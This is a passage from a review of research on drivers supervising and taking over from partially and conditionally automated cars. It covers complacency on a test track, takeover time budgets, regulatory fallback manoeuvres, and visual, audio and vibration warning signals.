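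The finding that pilots largely keep their hand-flying skills is in dispute. *Flying the Needles* (2016), a larger study, had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a precision approach by hand using raw instrument readings, and concluded that automation does erode fine-motor flying skills. The studies may have set different standards, because a pilot's control can become less precise long before his deviations count as significant errors. Long-haul pilots also make only a few flights a month, so they lack practice for reasons other than automation. The smaller study tested its 16 pilots only once, so it cannot show how well they flew ten years earlier. It seems safest to say that hand skills fade more slowly than the ability to keep track of the flight.

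### Seeing the danger and waiting

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) tested whether drivers who have used partial automation for half an hour will act when they are looking straight at an obstacle. The study took place on a track near Gothenburg with 106 Volvo employees, none of whom developed automated driving.

Each participant sat at the wheel of a Volvo that drove itself behind another car at up to 70 km/h. After 30 minutes, the car in front swerved around an obstacle, either an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag. The participant had glimpsed the obstacle from a bend seconds earlier and now had about three seconds before reaching it.

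The first 30 participants received only brief instructions and no reminders to watch the road. Eleven of them looked away for more than eight seconds at a stretch, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. Only one of them steered before their car braked by itself.

For the other 76 drivers, the car neither braked nor gave a warning, though it reminded them during the drive to keep their eyes on the road. Sixteen had read a two-page manual on the system's limits and their duty to supervise. The other 60 had attended half an hour of training, with videos, which explained that the car would not detect objects on the road. Half of those 60 also received reminders to keep their hands on the wheel. Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28%) hit the obstacle.

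| Instructions | Reminders | Obstacle | Drivers who hit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Eyes | Bag | 5 of 16 |
| Training | Eyes | Bag | 4 of 15 |
| Training | Eyes | Car | 3 of 15 |
| Training | Eyes and hands | Bag | 4 of 15 |
| Training | Eyes and hands | Car | 5 of 15 |

As intended, drivers who received the reminders spent more time looking ahead, about 93% of a five-second stretch shortly before the obstacle came into full view, compared with 76% in the first group. But 15 of the 21 drivers who crashed did not glance away at all in the last five seconds. Inattention still played some part. Among the trained drivers, 6 of the 16 who crashed had glanced away in those seconds, compared with 3 of the 44 who avoided the obstacle.

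Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, re-examined the videos of the same 76 drivers and timed when each one first looked surprised, touched the wheel, steered and braked. The drivers who crashed were generally later at every step, and some never touched the wheel. Drivers showed surprise earlier at the inflatable car than at the smaller bag, but they did not steer any earlier. Evidently, drivers could recognise that something was wrong without being sure whose job it was to respond.

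Of the drivers who crashed, 95% said afterwards that they had expected the car to act. One said he had been about to steer but thought the car would do it. Others pointed out that the car had kept its lane well and had slowed for the car in front throughout the drive. After half an hour of this, their expectation was reasonable, and it outweighed what the trainers had told them up to two weeks before. Drivers cannot easily see why a car that follows a moving vehicle smoothly would ignore a stationary one.

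Experiencing one failure did not reliably correct the expectation either. Halfway through the drive, the car drifted into the next lane for each of the 16 drivers who had read the manual. Six of them did nothing, and after 8 to 18 seconds the car steered itself back. A quarter of an hour later, five of the 16 hit the bag. Victor and colleagues suggest that drivers may not have applied the lesson to a different kind of problem, or may have regained their trust in the meantime. For the drivers who did nothing, the drift may even have reinforced the expectation, since the car had recovered without their help.

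#### How far to trust the test track

The 28% figure is a poor guide to how often this would happen on a public road. The participants knew they were in a test, with a safety driver in the back seat and no other traffic. Some said that hitting the target would probably not have been dangerous, and two of the five who hit the bag in the manual group had deliberately left the car to deal with it. Only drivers who reported high trust crashed, but the researchers asked about trust after the event, so drivers who had done nothing might have cited trust to explain why.

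The design also does not show how much the reminders and training helped. The only group without reminders was in a car that braked for itself, so nobody knows how many of them would have crashed without the automatic braking. The reminders and training may have prevented some crashes, though they did not prevent all of them.

Victor and colleagues had no group driving manually, but a more recent simulator study did. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* reports that drivers using partial automation started to respond to hazards later than manual drivers and came closer to a collision, although they were not consistently slower to look at the hazard. These results make it harder to attribute the whole delay to the unusual conditions of a test track.

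#### What gaze and grip leave out

Requiring hands on the wheel made no measurable difference in Gothenburg. Of the nine drivers who crashed under that requirement, seven had their hands on the wheel beforehand. Only 30 drivers were in that condition, so a moderate benefit could have gone unnoticed, and holding the wheel may matter more when the car needs immediate steering. In the simulator study *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, none of the 32 drivers stayed in their lane when partial automation reached its limits in a bend. Moving their hands to the wheel added to the delay in their response.

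The same 32 drivers also faced phantom braking, where the car brakes for no reason and the driver has to press the accelerator to override it. Twenty-five failed to override it. Half of the 32 had received the kind of information found in a car manual, so at least nine informed drivers failed. They needed to recognise within moments that this was the situation they had been told about.

Drivers can seemingly be taught that kind of recognition when the failure has visible warning signs. DeGuzman (2019) trained 16 drivers to identify predictable failures. When one was coming, they changed where they looked, and they put their hands on the wheel and took over sooner than they did for unpredictable failures. The comparison is small, and an obstacle that appears from behind another car gives far less warning.

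A camera that detects a wandering gaze, or a sensor that detects hands off the wheel, can get a driver to watch the road and hold the wheel, but she may still not know that the car isn't going to brake. Victor and colleagues concluded that carmakers should either build automation that does not depend on the driver or make it unmistakable that she is driving and the car is only assisting. The second option is difficult when the system drives well, because every uneventful half hour gives her more reason to believe that the car is doing the driving.

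## How long does a driver need to take over, and what happens if nobody does?

The drivers in Gothenburg who saw the obstacle and waited had received no signal to act. A Level 3 car must signal its driver to take over. The driver may be reading when the request comes, so safety depends on how much time she needs to resume driving, how much time she gets, and what the car does if she never responds.

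### From the request to stable control

Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013), in *Take over!*, staged a takeover in a BMW driving simulator. Thirty-two BMW employees rode along a three-lane motorway at up to 120 km/h while working on a visually demanding task, which half of them did on a handheld tablet. The researchers had told them that the automation was flawless and needed no watching unless it asked for help. Then a tone sounded and an icon appeared on the instrument panel as the car in front swerved and revealed a crash in their lane. Half the participants had 5 seconds before they would reach the crashed vehicles, and half had 7.

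A participant in this position has to leave the task, look at the road, and put her hands on the wheel and a foot on the pedals. She also has to understand what is ahead and whether the next lane is free, choose between braking and swerving, and act. These steps overlap, since she can reach for the wheel while still working out what she sees. Christian Gold and Klaus Bengler found that participants given a 5-second warning first looked at the road after about 0.7 seconds, had their hands on the wheel after 1.5 seconds, and made their first deliberate input after about 2.1 seconds. They therefore had roughly a second and a half between the first look and the first input to understand the scene and decide. They then still had to stop the car or settle it in another lane.

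Gold and colleagues counted an input as deliberate once the steering wheel turned by more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal moved by more than 10% of its travel. Smaller steering movements only stabilise the car, and lighter braking barely slows it. Many later experiments use the same thresholds, but others count any touch of the pedals or a button press, which makes takeover times hard to compare between studies.

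Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, also end the takeover time at the first deliberate input. They call the part of the time budget that is left after it the takeover buffer:

takeover buffer = time budget − takeover time

They treat the buffer as something a designer chooses in advance. The car would predict how long this driver needs in this situation, add a margin, and ask the driver to take over that far ahead. Measured afterwards, the difference between the time available and the time the driver needed can be negative, which means the system stopped driving before the driver was ready. In an earlier version of the review, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) use the term "rush control" for the hurried response of a driver who has to act before understanding the situation.

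### What two extra seconds bought

In the BMW simulator, participants given 5 seconds to take over made their first deliberate input after 2.10 seconds on average, and those given 7 seconds did so after 2.89, according to figures listed by Liang and colleagues. The second group used about 0.8 of their two extra seconds to decide, which left them about 4.1 seconds for the manoeuvre, compared with 2.9 for the first group.

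The drivers with less time acted sooner but drove worse. Three people in the 5-second group made unnecessary full stops or swerved onto the hard shoulder. Only a few people in either group looked over their shoulder before changing lanes, even though they did not know the middle lane was empty.

Gold and colleagues also had a group drive the same route manually. With 5 seconds to react, the strongest acceleration, braking or sideways, averaged 6.8 m/s² among participants taking over from automation and 2.9 m/s² among manual drivers. With 7 seconds, the averages were 5.7 and 1.8, so participants taking over with 7 seconds still manoeuvred about twice as hard as manual drivers with 5. The samples were small, with only five manual drivers in the 5-second comparison, and the difference between the two automated groups was not significant. But the gap between automated and manual driving was large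 in both conditions, even though the manual drivers had no warning tone.

This is why researchers distinguish takeover time from takeover quality, meaning how safely and smoothly the person acts after taking over. They measure quality much less consistently than time. Of the 36 simulator studies in Soares, Lobo and colleagues (2021), *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation*, only eight reported how many drivers crashed and nine reported time to collision, the time left before impact if nothing changes. Liang and colleagues count 38 indicators in use and find no accepted standard. Some indicators conflict. For example, a driver who brakes abruptly can keep a long time to collision but endanger whoever is behind.

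Drivers may not know how they responded when they took over. In the experiment described in OEM Off-Highway's *New Report Analyzes Safety of Humans Reacting to Autonomous Vehicle Failures*, more than three-quarters of drivers accelerated and steered after the automation disengaged instead of slowing down. A third of these drivers believed afterwards that they had braked. If only response time were measured, all of these cases could have counted as prompt takeovers.

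### Why the published times differ so much

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) contains the largest collection of timings, drawn from 129 experiments involving 4,556 participants. Its 520 average takeover times, one for each condition tested, ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds.

The extremes come from very different tasks. Participants took 0.87 seconds in an experiment where they had to brake when they saw a conspicuous red stop sign, while the 19.79-second average comes from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. An average across such different experiments depends on which ones researchers chose to run, so it is a poor estimate of how long a particular driver will take. The estimate is even worse because Zhang and colleagues included Level 2 systems and gave an experiment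 with 20 participants the same weight as one with 100.

Eriksson and Stanton (2017) studied non-emergency takeovers in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*. Twenty-six people rode along a simulated motorway at 70 mph and were asked to take over every 30 to 45 seconds. They took 1.9 to 25.7 seconds to resume control, according to Eureka's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*. Those busy with another task were slower, and their times varied more. *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, by Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, reports that the median was 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer than in studies with time pressure.

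The experiment cannot show that drivers "needed" up to 25.7 seconds, as Eureka's article says, because they had no deadline and so no reason to hurry. A driver in that position may finish a paragraph, check the mirrors and adjust the seat first. Zhang and colleagues borrow a distinction from the psychologist Heikki Summala between how fast drivers can respond and how fast they are motivated to. Emergency experiments come closer to measuring ability, while unhurried ones mostly measure what drivers choose to do. Designers need both kinds of data, and Eriksson and Stanton warned against using emergency data to set the lead time for routine handovers, as The Engineer's *UK team flags importance of transition time for driverless cars* reports.

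#### Are test drivers faster?

Takeover times from real test cars are mostly shorter than those from the experiments. *“Human” Problems in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Favarò, Eurich and Rizvi, 2019) covered 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, whose average times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Liang and colleagues used these data to calculate an overall average of 1.14 seconds, compared with 2.72 seconds in the experiments.

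That overall average must give more weight to manufacturers with more takeovers, because the simple mean of four averages that include 0.83 and 3.10 cannot be below about 1.4. It therefore mostly describes the fleets that reported the most cases. The slowest manufacturer's average was longer than the average in the experiments.

Liang and colleagues present the contrast as one between real cars and simulators, but the people in the cars are at least as likely an explanation. Manufacturers normally put trained staff in their test vehicles and pay them to watch the road and expect trouble, so these drivers resemble good Level 2 drivers more than Level 3 drivers. Zhang and colleagues' statistical model gives some idea of how much this matters. In the model, a Level 3 driver doing a visual task in an urgent situation takes 2.15 seconds to take over, while a Level 2 driver without the task takes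 about 1.5 seconds in the same situation. Practice would lower the second figure further, since drivers in the experiments were about a second faster the second time they took over.

Attention and practice could therefore account for most of the gap. They do not explain why one manufacturer's average was nearly four times another's, which might reflect differences in how the companies timed takeovers or in the kinds of failure involved. A regulator who used test-fleet data to set time budgets for the public would be assuming that customers are as attentive and practised as test drivers, and few will be.

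### Why the average is the wrong target

Takeover times have a long tail on the slow side. Nobody can respond in much less than half a second, but some people take many times the average. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a normal curve, has this shape. If T is the takeover time, the share of drivers who have not acted by time t is

P(T > t) = 1 − Φ[(ln t − μ) / σ]

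where Φ gives the share of a standard normal curve below a value, σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm, and μ = ln(mean) − σ²/2. Take the mean of 2.72 seconds from Zhang and colleagues and assume that σ is 0.6, which spreads the times a little more widely than most single experiments do. Then μ is 0.82 and the median is about 2.3 seconds.

A driver also needs time after her first input. Liang and colleagues describe an experiment with buffers of 3, 4, 5 and 6 seconds. The 4-second buffer was the shortest that kept collisions below the researchers' chosen limit, so the last column below uses that figure.

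| Time budget | Drivers who have not acted when it ends | Drivers with less than 4 s left after their first input |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 9% | 91% |
| 7 s | 3% | 32% |
| 10 s | 0.7% | 5% |

In this example, one driver in 33 has done nothing when the 7-second budget runs out, and about one in three does not have enough time to finish the manoeuvre, even though the budget is more than two and a half times the average takeover time.

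The percentages depend heavily on the assumed spread. About 0.03% of drivers have not acted after 10 seconds if σ is 0.4, compared with about 2% if σ is 0.8. The mean is the same in all three cases, so it is a poor guide to the drivers most at risk. Zhang and colleagues write that their analysis cannot support general guidelines on a safe time budget.

The example also uses the same distribution for all three budgets, although drivers take over more slowly when they have more time. They would probably do better than the table shows with 5 seconds, because they would hurry, and worse with 10. Adding three seconds to the budget therefore adds less than three seconds to the buffer.

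More seriously, experimenters often leave drivers who never respond out of the average, because they have no takeover time to report. Suppose one driver in 200 is asleep or ill when the request comes and never responds. At least 0.5% of requests will then go unanswered however long the car waits, and after about 10 seconds these drivers will be most of those who have not acted.

### What makes a takeover slower or faster

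Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment, which isolates one difference at a time. The table gives their average results.

| Difference between conditions | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with alert and without a task | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s |
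| Visual task with hands free | +0.29 s |
| Older rather than younger drivers | no clear effect |
| Able to anticipate the request | −0.54 s |
| Second takeover rather than first | −1.00 s |

The results for closed eyes, traffic and anticipation each come from five or fewer studies. The kind of signal also matters, as the next section explains.

Holding something is the clearest avoidable cause of delay, though how much delay it adds is uncertain. In Zhang and colleagues' model, which adjusts for other differences between experiments, the delay is about 0.6 seconds instead of 1.33. Shi and Bengler (2022), in *Overall Effects of Non-Driving Related Activities’ Characteristics on Takeover Performance*, looked only at Level 3 and found that having to put something away lengthened takeovers by 0.63 standard deviations, or about three-quarters of a second if the standard deviation is 1.2 seconds.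 Visual tasks lengthened them by about half as much. Shi and Bengler suggest giving drivers somewhere to put things down quickly, or building the screen into the car so they have nothing to hold. Zhang and colleagues would forbid handheld tasks wherever a takeover can be urgent.

Talking on the phone seems to delay a takeover less than dense traffic does. In an experiment by Moritz Körber and colleagues, which Liang and colleagues summarise, young drivers without another task took 2.58 seconds to take over in light traffic and 3.52 in dense traffic. A phone conversation raised these times only to 2.76 and 3.66. Dense traffic probably adds time because the driver has to check the other lanes before choosing what to do. If so, the slower response may be better, since a driver who acts just as quickly in dense traffic may have skipped the check.

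Surprisingly, age has no clear effect, even though reactions slow as people get older. One experiment, by Körber's group, found no significant difference, but in another, where drivers were reading beforehand, older people took 4.33 seconds to take over and younger people 3.61. Zhang and colleagues suggest that older drivers make up for slower reactions by being more cautious, for example by taking over promptly when they could wait, or by becoming less absorbed in the other task. That might help less in an emergency, when everyone is already responding as fast as possible. The experiments also included few people over 80.

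The effect of practice is a reason to be wary of nearly all the averages above. In 92 of the 129 experiments, the same people went through more than one condition, so many of the recorded takeovers were not their first. The owner of a Level 3 car might get her first urgent request months after buying it, possibly while holding a phone, and her takeover is likely to be slower than the published averages.

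### Can a time budget be too long?

Experimenters have recommended time budgets ranging from 5 to 15 seconds. Liang and colleagues list eleven such studies and, after subtracting the takeover times, get an average buffer of 6 seconds. But in eight of the eleven, the recommended budget was at least as long as the longest one tested. An experiment that compares 4 seconds with 7 can show that 7 is better, but not that it is enough.

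Longer time budgets eventually stop helping. In one experiment that tested budgets from 3 to 60 seconds, 10 seconds was judged an acceptable compromise between safety and efficiency. Liang and colleagues hypothesize that outcomes follow an inverted U, improving as the budget grows past the takeover time and then slowly getting worse. Their measure of outcome includes comfort and efficiency as well as safety, and they say safety stays high beyond the peak. The evidence therefore suggests that safety levels off rather than declines.

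A very early request can still be dangerous if the driver ignores it. Huang and Pitts warned in a 2022 study, cited by Liang and colleagues, that a driver may take a request for a false alarm when the road ahead looks clear. If the system later withdraws some requests because the problem went away, she will learn that she can wait. Even a driver who believes the request may finish what she is doing before responding. Preferences also differ, and in another study older participants preferred 45 seconds of warning to 15.

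Speed and the limits of sensors also restrict how much warning the car can give. At 120 km/h it covers 167 metres in 5 seconds, 233 in 7 and 333 in 10. A map can give minutes of notice that a motorway is ending, but sensors have to detect a crashed car, and they cannot do so when it is behind a lorry or round a bend. Drivers often get the least warning in the situations where they need the most time.

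Liang and colleagues propose that the car adapt its takeover time budget to the driver and the road. The idea is reasonable, but it depends on predicting a driver's takeover time before she starts to respond. Cameras and pedal sensors can detect whether her hands are full and her eyes are down, but how well she understands the traffic is much harder to measure. An adaptive system that predicted average takeover times well but slow ones badly would shorten the warning for some of the drivers who most need it.

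### When the driver does not respond

A car that hands over control when the takeover time runs out, whether or not the driver is ready, as in the BMW simulator, has no way to handle a sleeping driver. UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, requires automated lane keeping systems to handle this case. These systems drive the car at Level 3 on motorways and similar roads. The regulation calls the takeover request a transition demand.

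When an event can be foreseen, such as the end of the motorway, the system must issue the takeover demand early enough that the car could still stop before reaching it if the driver did nothing. When an event is unexpected, the system must issue the demand as soon as it detects the problem. The system keeps driving in the meantime and may slow down. If the driver does not take over, the car must escalate its warning.

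If the driver still does not respond, the car begins what the regulation calls a minimum risk manoeuvre. It switches on the hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally in its own lane. She can take control at any point before the car stops. After a severe failure, the system may start the manoeuvre immediately. If a collision is imminent, the system must brake or steer to avoid it without relying on her.

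These rules change what the timing experiments mean. A participant who did nothing in Gold and colleagues' scenario would have hit the crashed vehicles, whereas a car that follows the regulation and is working properly stops if the driver does nothing. If such a car waited 10 seconds, the 0.7% of requests in the worked example would mostly end in unwanted stops. Requests that nobody was in a state to answer would add to that number.

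The protection depends on the system detecting the problem and remaining able to drive. At 120 km/h, a car that waits 10 seconds and then brakes gently, at 3 m/s², takes a total of 21 seconds and 520 metres to stop. Throughout that time it has to keep its lane and its distance, possibly with a damaged sensor. If it never detects the obstacle, it issues no demand and makes no emergency stop. The Level 3 driver, who was allowed to look away, is then less able to catch the mistake than a Level 2 driver.

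A 2022 amendment allowed much higher speeds and automatic lane changes. The UN's vehicle regulators have since drafted a broader rule for automated driving systems. It relies heavily on a safety case, which is a structured argument by the manufacturer, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe. To cover driver takeovers, the safety case would have to show what happens with the slowest drivers and those who never respond, not just give an average takeover time. A later section covers who is liable after an unanswered demand.

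#### The danger of stopping in lane

Stopping in lane is safer than driving on with nobody in control, but it leaves a stationary car on a motorway. Both fatal BlueCruise crashes involved a stationary car on a motorway. A car that stops because its driver failed to respond could become an obstacle that another car's partial automation misses and that car's driver notices too late. Hazard lights and a gradual stop help the traffic directly behind slow down in time. They help less once the car has stopped and the next vehicle comes round a bend or from behind a lorry that changes lanes at the last moment.

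Moving to the hard shoulder, where there is one, would usually be better. But the car needs working side and rear sensors to cross lanes safely, and the fault that triggered the takeover demand may have disabled them. Soares and colleagues treat the ability to reach a safe place without the driver as a feature of Level 4, and a Level 3 car that could always do this would need its driver for much less.

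The driver may also try to take over after the manoeuvre has started. A driver who looks up after 11 seconds finds the car already braking and traffic closing from behind. She has to decide whether to let the car stop or to accelerate away, after watching the road for only a few seconds. Designers can make this less common by having the system wait longer before braking, but only if it can safely keep driving for that time.

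Speed matters more than any of these details. Braking at 3 m/s² takes 185 metres from 120 km/h but 46 from 60 km/h. A car that stops in its lane in a traffic jam behaves like the cars around it, but on an open motorway the following traffic may approach it at full speed. OEM Off-Highway describes results that led to a suggestion that cars with a human back-up might need a lower speed limit than conventional ones. A lower speed would give the driver more time to take over within the range of the car's sensors, and it would make the stop less dangerous if she didn't.

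## Which warning signals bring a driver back, and how well?

A Level 3 driver may be watching a film or typing a message when the car issues a takeover request, so the signal has to get her attention. A signal that gets her hands to the wheel quickly may not improve her steering afterwards, and experiments often find different effects on response time and steering.

An icon can show what is wrong and where, but only to a driver who is looking towards it. Sound reaches the driver wherever she looks, but music or conversation can mask it. People absorbed in a demanding visual task also sometimes fail to notice a sound they could easily hear, which psychologists call inattentional deafness. A driver can feel vibration without looking or listening, and passengers don't notice it, but it conveys little information. Designers can vary its strength, frequency, timing and location, but *Vibrotactile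 displays*, a survey of the research, reports a consensus that strength and frequency convey information poorly. That leaves timing and location, which can carry simple messages such as a rhythm or a buzz on one side.

Vibration also works only where the driver is touching the car. In a review of 19 takeover studies, *Automated vehicle's human-machine interfaces design with haptic feedback* (2026), vibration felt in the hands often produced faster responses than vibration in the seat. But a driver is always touching the seat, and she won't feel the steering wheel vibrate if she has let go of it.

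### Seven combinations in one simulator

*Multimodal warning design for take-over request in conditionally automated driving* (Yun and Yang, 2020) compared every combination of an icon, a beep and a vibrating seat. The 41 volunteers, aged 22 to 33, typed on phones, watched videos, read cartoons or played tablet games while a simulated car drove at 100 km/h. The car then issued a takeover request because a broken-down vehicle was blocking the lane 167 metres ahead, six seconds away. The icon was red and flashed in the position of a head-up display, which projects information into the driver's view of the road.

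| Signal | Average first reaction | Average time to lane change |
|---|---|---|
| Icon | 19.93 s | 42.36 s |
| Vibration | 2.11 s | 8.13 s |
| Sound | 2.20 s | 7.76 s |
| Icon and sound | 2.32 s | 8.00 s |
| Sound and vibration | 2.21 s | 7.12 s |
| Icon and vibration | 1.73 s | 7.42 s |
| All three | 1.75 s | 7.19 s |

With the icon alone, participants reacted on average about 14 seconds after the car would have reached the obstacle. The experimenter told participants who had not responded to start driving, so the average partly reflects when that instruction came. Many participants had evidently not noticed the icon. Lane position also appeared to be steadiest with the icon alone, probably because the car was still driving itself. Judging takeover quality only by lane position would therefore have ranked the icon first, even though it was the worst signal.

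Participants reacted almost half a second sooner to an icon with vibration than to a sound with vibration, but they did not change lanes any sooner. On average, they changed lanes slightly later with the icon and vibration, although that difference was not statistically significant.

Yun and Yang also tested two of the designs at a motorway exit, where participants had 15 seconds' notice. Adding vibration to the icon and beep made participants' first reaction 0.27 seconds faster, but they changed lanes 0.61 seconds later. A later lane change is not necessarily worse when there is time to check the mirrors.

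Yun and Yang concluded that all three signals together worked best overall and that no car should rely on an icon alone. The second conclusion is much better supported, because the six designs other than the icon alone differed only slightly and, judging by the degrees of freedom in the statistical tests, only about 28 of the 41 participants entered the comparison. Another simulator study, *Research on Multimodal Human-Machine Interface for Takeover Request of Automated Vehicles* by Wang, Wang and Cui, also found the shortest takeover times with all three signals, but icon and vibration performed worst of its four combinations. With sound and vibration, drivers took over about as fast as with an icon and sound, but they braked harder. The best pair may well depend on what the icon looks like, how strong the vibration is and what the driver was doing.

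### What the pooled experiments add

*The Effectiveness of Unimodal and Multimodal Warnings on Drivers' Response Time* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) combines 308 studies from 60 articles. It expresses each difference in response time as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. In the table, a positive value means the first option was faster.

| Comparison | g | 95% confidence interval |
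|---|---|---|
| Sound against no warning | 0.98 | 0.34 to 1.61 |
| Vibration against no warning | 0.77 | 0.22 to 1.32 |
| Visual against no warning | 0.83 | −0.50 to 2.16 |
| Vibration against visual | 0.74 | 0.11 to 1.37 |
| Sound and vibration against sound | 0.38 | 0.04 to 0.72 |
| Sound and vibration against vibration | 0.46 | 0.10 to 0.82 |
| All three against sound and vibration | 0.26 | −0.25 to 0.77 |

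The estimated effect of visual warnings is about as large as the others, but so uncertain that it could be zero. One would expect this if visual warnings work well for drivers who happen to see them and hardly at all for those who don't.

Adding vibration to a sound warning helps modestly. If response times have a standard deviation of 0.6 seconds, which is typical of Yun and Yang's experiment, an effect size (g) of 0.38 means drivers respond about 0.23 seconds sooner, in which time a car at 120 km/h travels nearly 8 metres. This could decide whether a driver who brakes late hits a stopped car, but it is much less than the difference between a 5-second and a 7-second time budget.

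The true effect also varies widely between studies. For adding vibration to sound, Zhu and colleagues estimated a between-study variance of 0.20, or a standard deviation of about 0.45. If the true effects follow a normal curve around the average of 0.38, about one in five is below zero, meaning that the vibration would slow drivers down in those settings.

Most of the 60 articles tested collision warnings for people who were already driving, and only a few tested takeover requests. Someone driving by hand is usually looking at the road, so these studies probably overstate how well visual signals would reach a Level 3 driver. The 2026 review of takeover studies is more relevant, and it found that vibration generally worked better than visual signals, particularly when the driver was busy with a visual task.

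### Why two signals can be faster than one

The simplest explanation for why two signals work better than one is redundancy. If a driver misses 5% of sounds and 10% of vibrations, and the misses are independent, she misses both only 0.5% of the time. Redundancy also saves time when she notices both. Suppose each signal is equally likely to take 0.4 or 0.8 seconds to register, independently of the other. Either one alone takes 0.6 seconds on average. With both, she waits 0.8 seconds only if both are slow, which happens a quarter of the time, so the average falls to 0.5 seconds. Psychologists call this a race, because the response starts as soon as the faster signal registers.

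The brain may also combine the signals, which is known as multisensory integration. Alex Meredith and Barry Stein showed in 1986 that sight, hearing and touch converge on cells in the superior colliculus, a part of the midbrain. If the signals add together there, people could respond faster than they would to whichever signal happened to register first. Researchers can test for this because a race has an upper limit:

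P(T ≤ t with both) ≤ P(T ≤ t with sound) + P(T ≤ t with vibration)

Here T is the response time. If 20% of people respond to the sound within a second and 15% to the vibration, at most 35% can respond to the pair within a second under a race. A higher share suggests that people are integrating the two signals. Comparisons of average response times, such as those in Zhu and colleagues' review, cannot distinguish between the two explanations. The difference matters for design because integration usually needs the signals to arrive close together in time, while a race still offers some protection if one is late.

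A third explanation is Christopher Wickens's multiple resource theory, which holds that people have partly separate pools of attention for different senses. A driver reading a message is using much of her visual attention, so an icon competes with the message, while a vibration mostly does not. The theory predicts that the best signal uses a sense that her activity leaves free, which fits the finding that vibration has its clearest advantage over icons during visual tasks. Sound might likewise be a poor choice for a driver on the phone.

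#### When more signals slow the driver down

Adding signals can slow a driver's response, so these explanations don't imply that a designer should keep adding them. *Take-over again* (Petermeijer, Bazilinskyy and colleagues, 2017) describes a simulator study by John Lee and colleagues in which adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front, reached its limits. Drivers warned by an icon, a sound, a vibrating seat and brake pulses braked 0.4 seconds later than drivers warned by only the icon and sound. In another study, people responded more slowly to sound and a visual cue together than to sound alone.

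Signals that differ in timing, location or apparent meaning may seem like several events instead of one, and the driver then has to work out how they are related. This may be why a third signal adds so little in cars. In a laboratory, people responded consistently faster to a combined light, tone and vibration than to two signals. But they only had to respond, while a driver also has to understand what action the signals call for.

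In Petermeijer and colleagues' own experiment, 24 people in a simulator received takeover requests by sound, seat vibration or both, about 7 seconds before reaching a stationary car. They touched the steering wheel sooner after both signals than after vibration alone, but did not brake or change lanes significantly sooner. *Assessing the Effects of Modalities of Takeover Request* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) compared sound alone with sound and a visual signal. Adding the visual signal had no overall effect, and reduced the risk of hitting something or drifting out of the lane only when drivers had 7 seconds instead of 5, which suggests that drivers need time to use what they see.

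### Requests without sound

More than 430 million people have disabling hearing loss, and many of them can legally drive. They may miss a takeover request that relies on a beep. Chu, Lo and Huang (2026), in *Multimodal Takeover Requests for Drivers with Hearing Loss*, therefore tested requests that used only visual signals and seat vibrations. Half of the 40 participants wore earplugs under noise-cancelling headphones that played white noise.

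Participants responded fastest when the visual signal and vibration were used together, without sound. On average, they first touched the controls after 1.38 seconds, compared with 1.61 for the visual signal alone and 1.65 for vibration alone, and began to steer around the obstacle after 2.13 seconds, compared with 2.50 and 2.55.

The visual signal worked far better here than in Yun and Yang's experiment, where people took almost 20 seconds to react to it. The most likely reason is that Yun and Yang's participants were looking down at phones and tablets, while Chu and colleagues' participants had their heads up. Their task was to pick the odd one out among items on a screen and say the answer aloud, which also left their hands free.

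Blocking the participants' hearing made no significant difference, but this is limited evidence about deaf drivers. No request in the experiment used sound, so the participants with headphones lost only background noise. With 20 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect, and Chu and colleagues warn against treating the groups as equivalent. More importantly, all the participants reported normal hearing, and people who have been deaf for years may scan the road differently. The experiment shows that a request can work without sound, but it does not measure how badly a sound-based request would fail a deaf driver.

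Some participants found the seat's vibration too weak and others found it too strong, so a car that relies on vibration would need to let owners adjust its strength.

### How much should a request tell the driver?

A request that tells the driver what to do might save her time, because she doesn't have to work it out herself. Chu and colleagues compared three kinds of message. A plain alert was a red circle or a vibration across the middle of the seat. An instruction was an arrow pointing towards the safer lane or a matching vibration pattern. An informative message showed which side another car was approaching from.

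Participants reacted to the plain alert about 0.15 seconds sooner than to the others. But when the visual signal and vibration came together, the plain alert led to the most violent manoeuvres, with a peak acceleration of 9.1 m/s², compared with 8.1 after instructions and 7.6 after information about traffic. Participants who knew where the other car was may have planned a gentler path before they moved. A gentler manoeuvre seems worth the extra 0.15 seconds unless a collision is very close.

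Participants given instructions by vibration alone took 2.94 seconds to start steering, the slowest result in the experiment, probably because they had to translate an unfamiliar pattern into a direction.

#### Left or right

A buzz on the left is hard to interpret because it could mean "go left" or "danger on the left". In simple laboratory tasks, people respond faster towards the side of a signal, but in realistic driving scenes, where they can see the danger, they tend to respond faster away from it.

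In *Take-over again*, the warning sounds and vibrations came from the left, the right or both sides. The experimenters did not explain the directions to participants, and either lane was safe. Nearly everyone passed the stationary car on the left whatever the signal, and most participants said afterwards they had not realised any signal had a direction. The experiment took place in Germany, where drivers normally overtake on the left, so habit may have outweighed a cue they barely noticed.

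Explaining the cue helps, but drivers still mistake the direction too often. In Petermeijer, Cieler and de Winter (2017), *Comparing spatially static and dynamic vibrotactile take-over requests in the driver seat*, 18 people knew that they should follow the vibration. They identified the side correctly 94% of the time when they were sitting still and the vibration stayed on one side, but only 74% of the time when it moved across the seat and they had been doing a memory task in the automated car. Guessing would give 50%, so if people who missed the direction guessed, only about 48% picked it up in that worst condition. The differences between conditions were not statistically significant, but even the best result would send one driver in 17 the wrong way, which is too many if the other lane is occupied.

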